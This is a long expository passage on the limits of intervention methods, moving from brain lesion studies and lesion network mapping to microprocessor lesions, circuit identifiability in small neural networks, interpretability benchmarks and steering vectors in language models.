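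In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, after which they ignored everything on the opposite side of their visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps to direct the eyes, from the undamaged half of the brain, and the cats began to respond to that side again. The more likely explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other, and that the first operation had upset the balance between them. A simpler but less likely reading is that the healthy colliculus was a "blindness centre".

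### Slow recovery and sudden loss

The superior colliculus also shows how redundancy can hide what a part does. Monkeys can start a rapid eye movement through the colliculus or through the frontal eye field, an area of cortex with its own connection to the brainstem. Bell and Bultitude report that permanent damage to either area causes only a temporary problem, while damage to both causes a lasting one. This looks like the system that outputs the larger of two numbers, where removing one changes nothing if the other remains.

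When researchers temporarily silenced the colliculus with an anaesthetic and stimulated the frontal eye field, they could produce an eye movement in only about half of cases, and the eyes then landed in unusually variable places. So the frontal eye field cannot take over from the colliculus immediately. It apparently can after a permanent lesion because the brain has had time to reorganise, so a researcher who tests the animal weeks later is studying the reorganised brain.

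Temporary silencing avoids this problem, but the sudden loss of an area can make it look necessary for performing a skill when it is not. Timothy Otchy and his colleagues demonstrated this in 2015 with rats that had learned to press a lever twice with a precise pause in between. Silencing the motor cortex with a drug badly disrupted the skill, yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could perform it once they had recovered from the operation. In related experiments from the same laboratory, rats without a motor cortex could not learn the skill, so the area evidently matters for learning it.

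The team found the explanation by studying songbirds. Zebra finches have a brain area called Nif that sends signals to another, HVC, which controls song. Silencing Nif ruined the song, making the bird sound much like one with a damaged HVC. Recordings showed that HVC's activity was also abnormal. When the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the song and HVC's activity were both disturbed at first and recovered together over a day or two. HVC can produce the song without Nif, but losing Nif's signals abruptly disrupts it. This is close to Gregory's radio, since a change in one place caused a fault in another.

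Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, discuss a distinction between instructive and permissive brain areas that fits these results. An instructive area supplies information that shapes the behaviour, while a permissive area only has to work normally for other areas to function. Some researchers treat recovery from a permanent lesion as a sign that the area was only permissive. Slonina and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because another circuit might learn to do what an instructive area once did. Animals can also find another way to solve the task. For example, damage to the auditory cortex makes it much harder for an animal to tell a rising tone from a falling one if both cover the same range of pitches. If the ranges only partly overlap, the impairment is mild, because the animal can listen to the first or last pitch and ignore the direction.

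Even a complete recovery does not mean that the old mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of zebra finches. Ten days later the birds' songs did not resemble the originals. By about day 70 they were very similar again, but HVC was still much less active at night than in untreated birds. The recordings of individual neurons were made at night, when the birds were not singing, so they do not show directly how HVC produced the recovered song. They do suggest that a brain can recover a behaviour while in a different internal state.

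Some lesions mislead because they destroy more than their target. Researchers used to remove monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, by suction. The monkeys then had trouble learning that a reward had moved from one object to another, and reacted abnormally to frightening things. Later researchers instead injected a toxin that kills neurons but spares fibres passing through from elsewhere, and their monkeys had neither problem. To check whether damage to the fibres was the cause, they used suction on only a small strip where the fibres run, and both problems came back. Monkeys with either kind of full lesion kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, so the area does seem to help update what things are worth.

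Removing the tissue by suction was what philosophers call a "fat-handed" intervention, meaning that it affected more than its intended target, and researchers drew the wrong conclusion from it for years. They found the mistake when they made the same lesion by a different method, which should have given the same result if they had been right.

### Patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. Molaison's seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He forgot people he had just met and conversations he had just had.

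The psychologist Brenda Milner found that much of Henry Molaison's memory had survived his brain surgery. He could repeat a string of digits about as well as anyone else. She also asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He made fewer mistakes each day for three days, although he could not remember doing it before. Milner concluded that the brain learns skills, remembers events and holds things in mind for a moment in three different ways.

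H.M.'s case was a single dissociation, so it might have shown only that remembering events is the most demanding kind of memory. Studies of other patients answered this objection. In 1970 Shallice and Warrington described K.F., who could hold only one or two spoken digits in mind but had normal long-term memory. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and her colleagues asked people to predict rain or sunshine from sets of cards that were only loosely related to the weather. People with amnesia improved over the first 50 trials about as much as healthy people, but remembered little about the session. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the session well but did not improve.

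H.M.'s surgery was a less reliable guide to which tissue mattered. In the 1970s Mortimer Mishkin removed the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring structure, from monkeys and found that they could no longer recognise objects they had seen. Removing either one alone had only a mild effect, so the two structures seemed to share this function. But he removed them by suction and had to damage the adjacent cortex to reach them. Bell and Bultitude describe later findings that damage to that cortex alone caused similar memory problems, while a toxin that destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala but spared the cortex and passing fibres caused none on this kind of task. A post-mortem examination of H.M.'s brain found that parts of the hippocampus and amygdala remained, and it also found unexpected damage to white matter.

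The hippocampus is still important. In 1986 researchers reported on R.B., a patient who became amnesic after heart surgery, when his brain didn't get enough blood. After he died, they examined his brain under a microscope and found that the only damage likely to explain his amnesia was the loss of one strip of cells in the hippocampus on each side. His amnesia was milder than H.M.'s. The hippocampus is evidently needed for remembering events, but the surrounding cortex can handle much of object recognition without it.

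So researchers corrected the anatomy several times without abandoning the separation of memory systems. The evidence for it came from many patients with different injuries, opposite patterns of failure across tasks, and animal lesions made in more than one way. The claim was also modest, since it held only that these kinds of memory can fail separately and did not explain how the brain stores any of them. To learn that, researchers had to record from the hippocampus. In 1973, for example, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that brief bursts of stimulation strengthened connections between its neurons for hours, which is one way a brain might keep a memory.

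### Lesion network mapping

People can develop amnesia from damage outside the hippocampus, and *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives similar examples for disorders of movement. If patients with the same symptom have lesions in different places, those places may all belong to one network. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and their colleagues introduced lesion network mapping, a way to look for such a network. Researchers have since applied it to conditions from migraine to schizophrenia, and some have used it to choose targets for brain stimulation.

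To apply the method, researchers first mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest to measure how closely activity at the lesion site rises and falls with activity in the rest of the brain. This gives a connectivity map for each patient, based on healthy people's connections rather than the patient's own. Finally, they combine the maps and look for regions connected to most of the lesions.

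In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed how little these steps do. Divide the brain into about 1,000 regions and put the average connectivity between every pair into a table, C, with a row for each region. Let m be a list with a 1 for the region that a patient's lesion destroyed and a 0 for every other region. Multiplying m by C just picks out that region's row, and combining the patients adds up the rows:

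map = m₁C + m₂C + m₃C + …

Every study that uses the same healthy volunteers uses the same table and differs only in which rows it adds. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the sum approaches the sum of all the rows, which measures how well connected each region is to the whole brain and does not depend on the illness being studied. The shortcut reduced the computing time for 50 lesions from 10 hours or more to under 10 seconds. Across 200 real and synthetic lesions, its maps had an average correlation of 0.96 with those from the full procedure.

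An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose one region, a hub, has a connectivity of 0.5 with every other region, while the other, ordinary regions have 0.3 with one another and 1 with themselves. Ten patients each have a lesion in a different ordinary region. The lesions' average connectivity is 0.5 to the hub, (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.37 to each damaged region, and 0.3 to each undamaged ordinary region. The hub has the highest average whichever ten ordinary regions are damaged, so it would look like the centre of whatever illness the patients had.

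Real maps show the same tendency. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found 201 publications about the method, covering 101 conditions, and reanalysed 102 maps from 72 of the studies. Parts of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74 percent of the maps. The sum of all the rows was detectable at a statistically significant level in 78 of the 102 maps.

For comparison, they then took lesions from patients who no longer felt in control of their own movements and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the real map. For addiction, a map from 100 lesions in patients with mixed symptoms correlated with the original at 0.93, and one from 100 synthetic lesions at 0.71. Of the 78 maps for which they had lesion data, 70 could not be distinguished from maps of random lesions, even by a lenient criterion.

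These last figures are the most damaging, because we cannot learn much about real lesions from a method that gives much the same answer for random ones. Some of the other figures are less damaging than they sound. The average correlation between published maps was 0.40, and two maps with that correlation share only 16 percent of their variation. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also report that nine general features of the table C account for 93 percent of the variation in the maps. But two conditions could have different maps because they combine the same nine features in different proportions.

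### The defenders' reply

*‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Voyles Askham, 2026) reports the response of Fox and Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method. Siddiqi once shared the doubt that maps drawn from a single table could distinguish between people, but says he changed his mind after failing to "break" the method with strict tests. He and Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. They argue that van den Heuvel's team left out the step that deals with the overlap, a comparison with lesions that cause other symptoms. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, for example, compares its patients with 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes.

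Van den Heuvel and colleagues had considered this test and thought it weak. Lesions from many syndromes are scattered over the brain, so together they approximate the sum of all the rows, and almost any group of lesions that cluster a little will differ from that sum. In their simulations, 64 percent of lesion sets with only slight overlap passed the standard tests. The criticism is fair, but the test still has some value, because clustering among the lesions behind a symptom is a fact about that symptom. However, a significant result may show little more than this clustering, which researchers could have seen without any connectivity data.

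Outside researchers mostly took a middle position. František Váša of King's College London told Voyles Askham that the critique raised important concerns but had not ruled out that the maps contain something specific to a condition. He also cited a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' difficulties after a stroke. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published a clear "cookbook" for the analysis, so other users could easily have missed how important the tests were.

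In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues used a stricter random control in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between patients' lesions. They then tested, at each point in the brain, whether the real lesions were more consistently connected to it than the relocated ones were. The threshold is higher at a hub because random lesions are strongly connected to it too.

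| Lesions | What survived the test |
|---|---|
| Visual problems (40 patients) | Visual cortex and the relay that supplies it |
| Amnesia (43 patients) | Parts of the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus |
| Stuttering (20 patients) | The putamen, a region involved in movement |
| Migraine (11 sites) | Nothing |
| 100 real lesions with mixed symptoms | Nothing |
| 100 synthetic lesions | Nothing |

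The mixed lesions are the best evidence that the maps did not pass this test just by reflecting where the arteries run. Real strokes never land at random, but the mixed lesions were also real and produced nothing. The surviving maps are plausible, though the visual and amnesia maps mostly confirm what neurologists already knew. The migraine result matters for the published literature because the original migraine map was one of those that resembled the general pattern. Only 8 of the 78 maps that van den Heuvel and colleagues tested stood out from maps of random lesions, while three of the four conditions in the table did. But the two tests were different, and four conditions are too few to show how many published maps would pass the stricter one.

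In November 2026, Han, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar control to depression in *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit*. They took places where 105 patients had unusually little grey matter and relocated them 10,000 times. A circuit remained after this control, and they found it again in a second group of 1,265 patients. Unlike lesions, these places are statistical departures from the normal range, and Han and colleagues say there is no proof that they disturb anything. The study avoids the criticism about random maps, but it lacks the main advantage of lesion evidence, which is that something was actually removed.

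The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* quotes Fox's view that the most important test of a brain map is whether it helps patients, which several clinical trials are examining. That is the right question for a doctor choosing where to stimulate, but the answer would not settle what the map means. Stimulating a well-connected hub might help people with many different conditions, just as chlorpromazine calmed patients whatever was wrong with them. A trial would be more informative if it compared the target from a condition's own map with an equally well-connected target that the map did not pick out.

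Cui and colleagues had one way to check their method against known answers. They gave it the places in the brain that become active when healthy people use language, move or think about other people's thoughts, and it recovered the networks that earlier research had linked to each activity. Nobody has such answers for the lesions themselves, which is one reason some neuroscientists have tried their field's methods on a microprocessor, where the complete wiring is known.

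## Tests on machines and small networks that can be checked completely

Researchers can test a method much more directly on a machine that people designed, or on a network small enough to examine completely, than on a brain. They can apply the method as if they knew nothing about the system, then compare their conclusions with the known mechanism. A method that fails on a simple system deserves less trust on a complicated one. Passing is weaker evidence, because the method may work only on simple systems.

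### Lazebnik's radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. His colleagues were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject but seemed to understand it less and less. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem that already has a solution. So in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair his old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components.

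The biologists would buy a large supply of identical working radios and remove parts one at a time. Sometimes the sound would get a little worse. Eventually someone would stop the music by pulling out a wire, trace the wire to a long metal rod, and name the rod the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would then discover that some radios play perfectly well without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two camps would argue until somebody noticed a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. Presumably the rod and the graphite object are aerials for different wavebands. The experimental results were all correct, but each held only for one position of a switch the biologists hadn't noticed.

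If one part of the radio had burnt black, the biologists could repair the radio by replacing it. But the radio also has tunable parts, and if several of these are slightly out of tune, every part still looks normal and every connection is in place. A complete list of parts, and of what happens when each is missing, would not help. Lazebnik thought an engineer would succeed because a circuit diagram gives quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, from which the engineer can calculate what the radio should be doing.

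This was satire, and Lazebnik decided how his imaginary biologists would behave. His own radio stayed broken, partly because its diagram had gone missing.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Two neuroscientists, Jonas and Kording, later carried out a real version of the test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical form, the Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running old games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal.

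They then lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Disabling some of the 186 transistors in the last row stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might report having found the part responsible for that one behavior. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading" because transistors make up small circuits that do simple operations such as adding two digits, and every game uses these circuits.

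An invented case shows how such a transistor could seem to belong to one game. Suppose forcing it on makes an adder always carry a 1 into a certain column. A game will start normally if that carry was going to be 1 anyway, or if nothing important depends on the sum. It will crash if it needs a 0 there. Donkey Kong might be the only one of the three that happens to need a 0 before the first frame, but among hundreds of other games there would probably be many more. If a transistor is essential to a third of all games, the chance that it stops exactly one of three games picked at random is

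3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9,

or 44 percent. With so few behaviours to compare, a part that many games need can easily look as if it serves only one.

Lesions to the chip also produce a double dissociation, a result neuropsychologists have trusted more than any single loss. One lesion stops Donkey Kong but spares Space Invaders, while another does the reverse. As with Plaut's damaged reading network, this correctly implies that more than one thing can go wrong, but the chip does not have a separate part for each game.

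Other standard methods did no better. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had anything directly to do with brightness. They also looked for influences between regions with a statistical method that checks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. This method correctly suggested that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, which certainly exists. Jonas and Kording could not have known which of these conclusions to keep without the chip's design.

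They were hoping to approach an explanation that computing students learn in their first years. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Nothing in the table above would lead anyone to this explanation.

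### Was it a fair test?

Starting a game mixes many different operations. Jonas and Kording point out that they would have learned more from the damaging lesions if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. A neuroscientist would likewise want a task that requires only one kind of computation, but such a task is extremely difficult to find for a brain. Jonas and Kording also grant that removing larger pieces, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate the console's functions, though they would not call that understanding.

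The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski raised other objections in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, calling the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain has many circuits that can substitute for one another, that its connections change as it learns, and that it evolved instead of being designed. The redundant circuits are a weak defense of the methods, because redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret.

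His best objection is that a processor's software is separate from its hardware. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are not part of the chip, so the chip had no Donkey Kong part to find. In a brain, learning changes the connections themselves, so a part that serves one behaviour is at least possible. The experiment therefore shows that lesions can suggest specialised parts where none exist, but not how often this happens in brains.

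Artificial neural networks are closer to brains in this respect, because what they learn is stored in the strengths of their connections. Nobody writes the program, so researchers have no design to check an explanation against. But if the network is small enough, they can list every possible explanation of a certain kind and count how many pass the usual tests.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

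In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections in total. They asked whether explanations of such a network are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits the evidence.

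There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One way is to compute P = "A or B" and Q = "not both", then answer 1 if P and Q are both 1. Another is to compute R = "A but not B" and S = "B but not A", then answer 1 if either is 1.

| A | B | P | Q | R | S | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

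Each method produces the same final column, so researchers cannot tell from the network's answers which one it uses. They need to intervene on the intermediate steps, and they usually measure success by interchange intervention accuracy.

To calculate it, they first choose an algorithm and a mapping, a claim about which neurons hold which of the algorithm's variables and which activations count as 0 or 1. They take two inputs, a base b and a source s. They run the algorithm on s, note the value of one variable, and run it again on b with that variable forced to the noted value. Then they do the same to the network, patching the corresponding neurons' activations from the run on s into the run on b. The accuracy is

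IIA = (pairs b, s on which the two final outputs agree) / (all pairs b, s).

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. With b = (0, 0) and s = (1, 1), patching P gives P = 1 and Q = 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Patching R instead gives R = 0 and S = 0, and the output should stay at 0. The test is demanding because the algorithm has to predict the network's output in a state that neither input would produce by itself. An IIA of 1 means that the prediction is correct for every pair.

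Researchers can look for an explanation from either end. They can find a circuit and then work out what it computes, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for circuits and readings, and tried two candidate algorithms on this network:

1. They listed every circuit and ran each one alone, with everything outside it deleted. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.
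2. For each perfect circuit, they went through it layer by layer and listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 altogether.
3. For each candidate algorithm, they tried every group of neurons and every mapping that might hold its variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, leaving out those that were only narrower versions of another, and both algorithms had some.

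So neither the place nor the algorithm was unique, even with perfect scores on tests that researchers usually have to settle for passing approximately.

### How different are the explanations?

These numbers are alarming, but some of the explanations are nearly the same. In another XOR network of the same size, one first-layer neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. If we count activations above −0.003 as 1, the neuron computes "not both", and if we raise the threshold to 0.321, it computes "neither". The search counts these as competing interpretations, but both roughly describe a neuron whose activation falls as more inputs change from 0 to 1.

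Two other readings of the same circuit differ only in what the last neuron computes from signals X and Y. It computes "not X" in one reading and "Y but not X" in the other. These give different outputs only when X and Y are both 0, and according to both readings the earlier gates can never produce that combination. An experimenter could force both signals to 0 and observe the output, but this would test the circuit in a state outside its normal operation.

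The tests also ruled out most candidates. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this second network and could map only four onto it perfectly.

That still leaves four candidates rather than one, and P and R really do disagree. Both algorithms can pass because each makes its predictions about different neurons, or about different ranges of activation. A pragmatist might reply that this does no harm as long as every explanation lets us predict and control the network. That is a good reply if the explanations agree about every experiment anyone could do. Physicists, for example, are content to have both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. The reply is weaker if the explanations have only agreed so far, because someone who relies on the wrong one may be surprised by the next intervention.

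Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave only one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a circuit in favor of a completely different one.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The problem grew with network size in further tests by Méloux and colleagues. They trained many more networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the team had to skip the largest circuits. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

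By contrast, when they trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. This makes sense if a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity to support alternative explanations.

Language models are far larger than these networks, but they also learn far more tasks. The two trends have opposite effects, and the small networks do not show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the part they could search was another tiny network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why, which seems fair to me but does not show that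 the problem persists.

### A map that does the work

In a language model, a variable may not sit in any particular neurons, because the model can spread it over a whole layer. Researchers therefore often train a function, φ, that converts a layer's activation h into a new list of numbers of the same length. They treat some of the new numbers, u, as the algorithm's variable, and the rest, r, as everything else. To intervene, they take u from the source run and r from the base run, and convert back:

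patched h = φ⁻¹(u from s, r from b).

Usually φ is linear and amounts to a rotation. The general definition of a match between network and algorithm does not require this, however, and some researchers have found information in networks that is not arranged so simply.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. Any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for that task perfectly, under these assumptions:

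- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each input producing a different activation. φ can therefore identify the input from the activation and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. When mapping back, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. φ then implements the algorithm, so the network doesn't have to.

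Sutter and colleagues tried to find such a map, because a proof that one exists does not mean that anyone can find it. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana next. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names.

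A flexible enough φ reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models with random connections. These models cannot do the task and contain no algorithm for it, so the algorithm must have come from φ. The method also worked, though less well, on the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover any of these models, and in practice the problem extends beyond the cases it covers.

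An untrained network is a useful control here for the same reason that randomly placed lesions were useful in exposing the weakness of lesion network mapping.

The obvious remedy is to restrict φ. With linear maps, the IIA followed the largest model's performance much more closely and came near to perfect only once training had finished. This suggests that restricted maps capture something about the network. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in a particular way, and researchers will miss anything stored differently. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they cannot give a formal reason. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also do part of the task themselves.

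A map can also be checked on new material. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and it failed. A map onto the model's own record of the order of names should work for any names the model can handle. But the flexible maps did work on new sentences with names from the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this failure.

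### Planting a mechanism

Listing every explanation is impossible for networks much bigger than the XOR networks. Researchers can instead build a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, around a mechanism they choose and test whether a method finds it. A tool called Tracr builds such networks by converting programs into a transformer's connection strengths. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. The resulting network certainly runs the program, but it is very unlike a trained network because most of its connection strengths and activations are zero.

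Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used such compiled networks as patterns for more natural ones. They assigned each part of the compiled network a counterpart in a new network, and trained the new one to meet three demands:

- It gives the right answers.
- Patching a part that has a counterpart changes the output exactly as it would in the compiled network.
- Patching any other part changes nothing.

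Earlier researchers had left out the last requirement, so the assigned parts of their networks could behave correctly in every test while unassigned parts did some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues included that requirement and produced 86 networks with connection strengths much more like those from ordinary training. They compared five methods of finding circuits on 16 of these networks.

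Some of the methods did well. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which whole parts to keep. A much faster method estimates the effect of each patch from the slope of the output, without patching. It did badly when it measured the slope at a single point, but was a strong rival to ACDC when it averaged the slope along the path between the two activations. Earlier comparisons of ACDC with its rivals gave a much less clear picture, because researchers had to judge the methods against circuits that other people had worked out by hand and might have got wrong.

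This is real evidence that intervening on parts can recover a mechanism, but the test favored the methods. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks so that patching would give clean results, then tested methods that mostly rely on patching or on estimates of it. Networks are not ordinarily trained this way. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that the tasks are also simple, because somebody has to design each circuit by hand.

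Planting a mechanism is also difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs to the collection. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight.

### Marking the score itself

Researchers searching for a circuit in a real language model need a score to compare candidates. They usually use faithfulness, which measures how close the model's output stays to the original when everything outside the circuit is replaced. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used ten of the planted mechanisms to test whether the right circuit scores higher on faithfulness than other candidates.

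They made rivals to each known circuit by swapping some of its parts for the same number of parts from outside it. Then they compared the faithfulness score with a separate measure, how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new inputs. The known circuits did so at least 97 percent of the time. When the known circuit and a rival differed on this measure, the score sometimes chose the worse of the two, and how often depended on what the researchers had put in place of the missing parts:

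| Replacement | Comparisons in which the score chose the worse circuit |
|---|---|
| Activations from other inputs | 0 to 9% |
| Average activations | 0 to 16% |
| Zeros | 0 to 77% |

The ranges cover the ten networks. When activations were replaced with those from other inputs, the mistakes were trivial and lowered agreement with the full network by at most about a third of a percentage point on average. When they were replaced with zeros, the mistakes could be severe. In one network, the score ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 72 percent of comparisons, although those altered circuits agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often.

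Geng and colleagues attribute this to the circuit's parts receiving inputs they would never normally get. The parts still work, but a wrong circuit may happen to handle these inputs better than the right one. Their measure of agreement also fills in the missing parts with activations from other inputs, which gives that method an advantage in the table, but a gap of 61 points is too large to be explained by the choice of measure.

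In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers, trained in the ordinary way, as RASP programs that do exactly the same computation. They then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. In networks that could handle inputs longer than any they had trained on, the researchers often found a simple program that people can read.

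Researchers had no planted answer to compare these programs with, and another short program might fit equally well. But because these programs apply to sequences of any length, researchers can keep testing their predictions on longer sequences. XOR doesn't allow this because it has only four inputs, and no new input can distinguish two explanations that agree on all four.

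## Steering experiments on language models

Researchers who plant a mechanism in a small network can check their conclusions against a known answer, but nobody has such an answer for a full-sized language model. Researchers usually pick a steering vector's label, such as "politeness", before they make the vector, so the label needs separate evidence.

### Making a steering vector

The usual steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, often at the last token. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

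| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| First polite prompt | (6, 1, 2) |
| Second polite prompt | (2, 1, 0) |
| **Average of the polite prompts** | **(4, 1, 1)** |
| First rude prompt | (3, 0, 2) |
| Second rude prompt | (−1, 0, 0) |
| **Average of the rude prompts** | **(1, 0, 1)** |

The steering vector is v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 1) = (3, 1, 0). If a new prompt gives the activation (2, 0, 1), steering with a strength of 2 changes it to

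(2, 0, 1) + 2 × (3, 1, 0) = (8, 2, 1),

and the later layers carry on from there.

The third number varies in the same way within both sets, so it cancels out. Any number that differs between the sets stays in the vector, even if it has nothing to do with politeness. Suppose the later layers use the first number to set the tone of the reply, while the second only records that the prompt contained the word "please". Adding v will make the model more polite, and the researcher will have no reason to suspect that part of the vector does nothing.

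### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested steering on 500 concepts in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each steering method 144 training examples per concept, then steered the models while they answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (a), how well it followed the instruction (b) and how fluent it was (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

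score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which counts as 0 if any of the ratings is 0. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores nothing.

They also tested how well a direction detects whether a text contains the concept. The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

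| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Direction trained to steer and detect | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe (direction trained only to detect) | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model in words worked much better than any kind of steering. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used one feature out of millions, and these averages suggest it was an unusually good one.

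The comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically written feature labels. These labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so some features may have failed because their labels were wrong. The models are also small and date from 2024. Later methods steer better, partly because they train more than just the steering direction.

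### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The probe in the table detects concepts about as well as the difference between averages does, but it is much worse at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The probe detects concepts better than the features chosen by their labels but steers worse, so detection and steering cannot be two measures of a single quality. Neuropsychologists make the same argument from a double dissociation.

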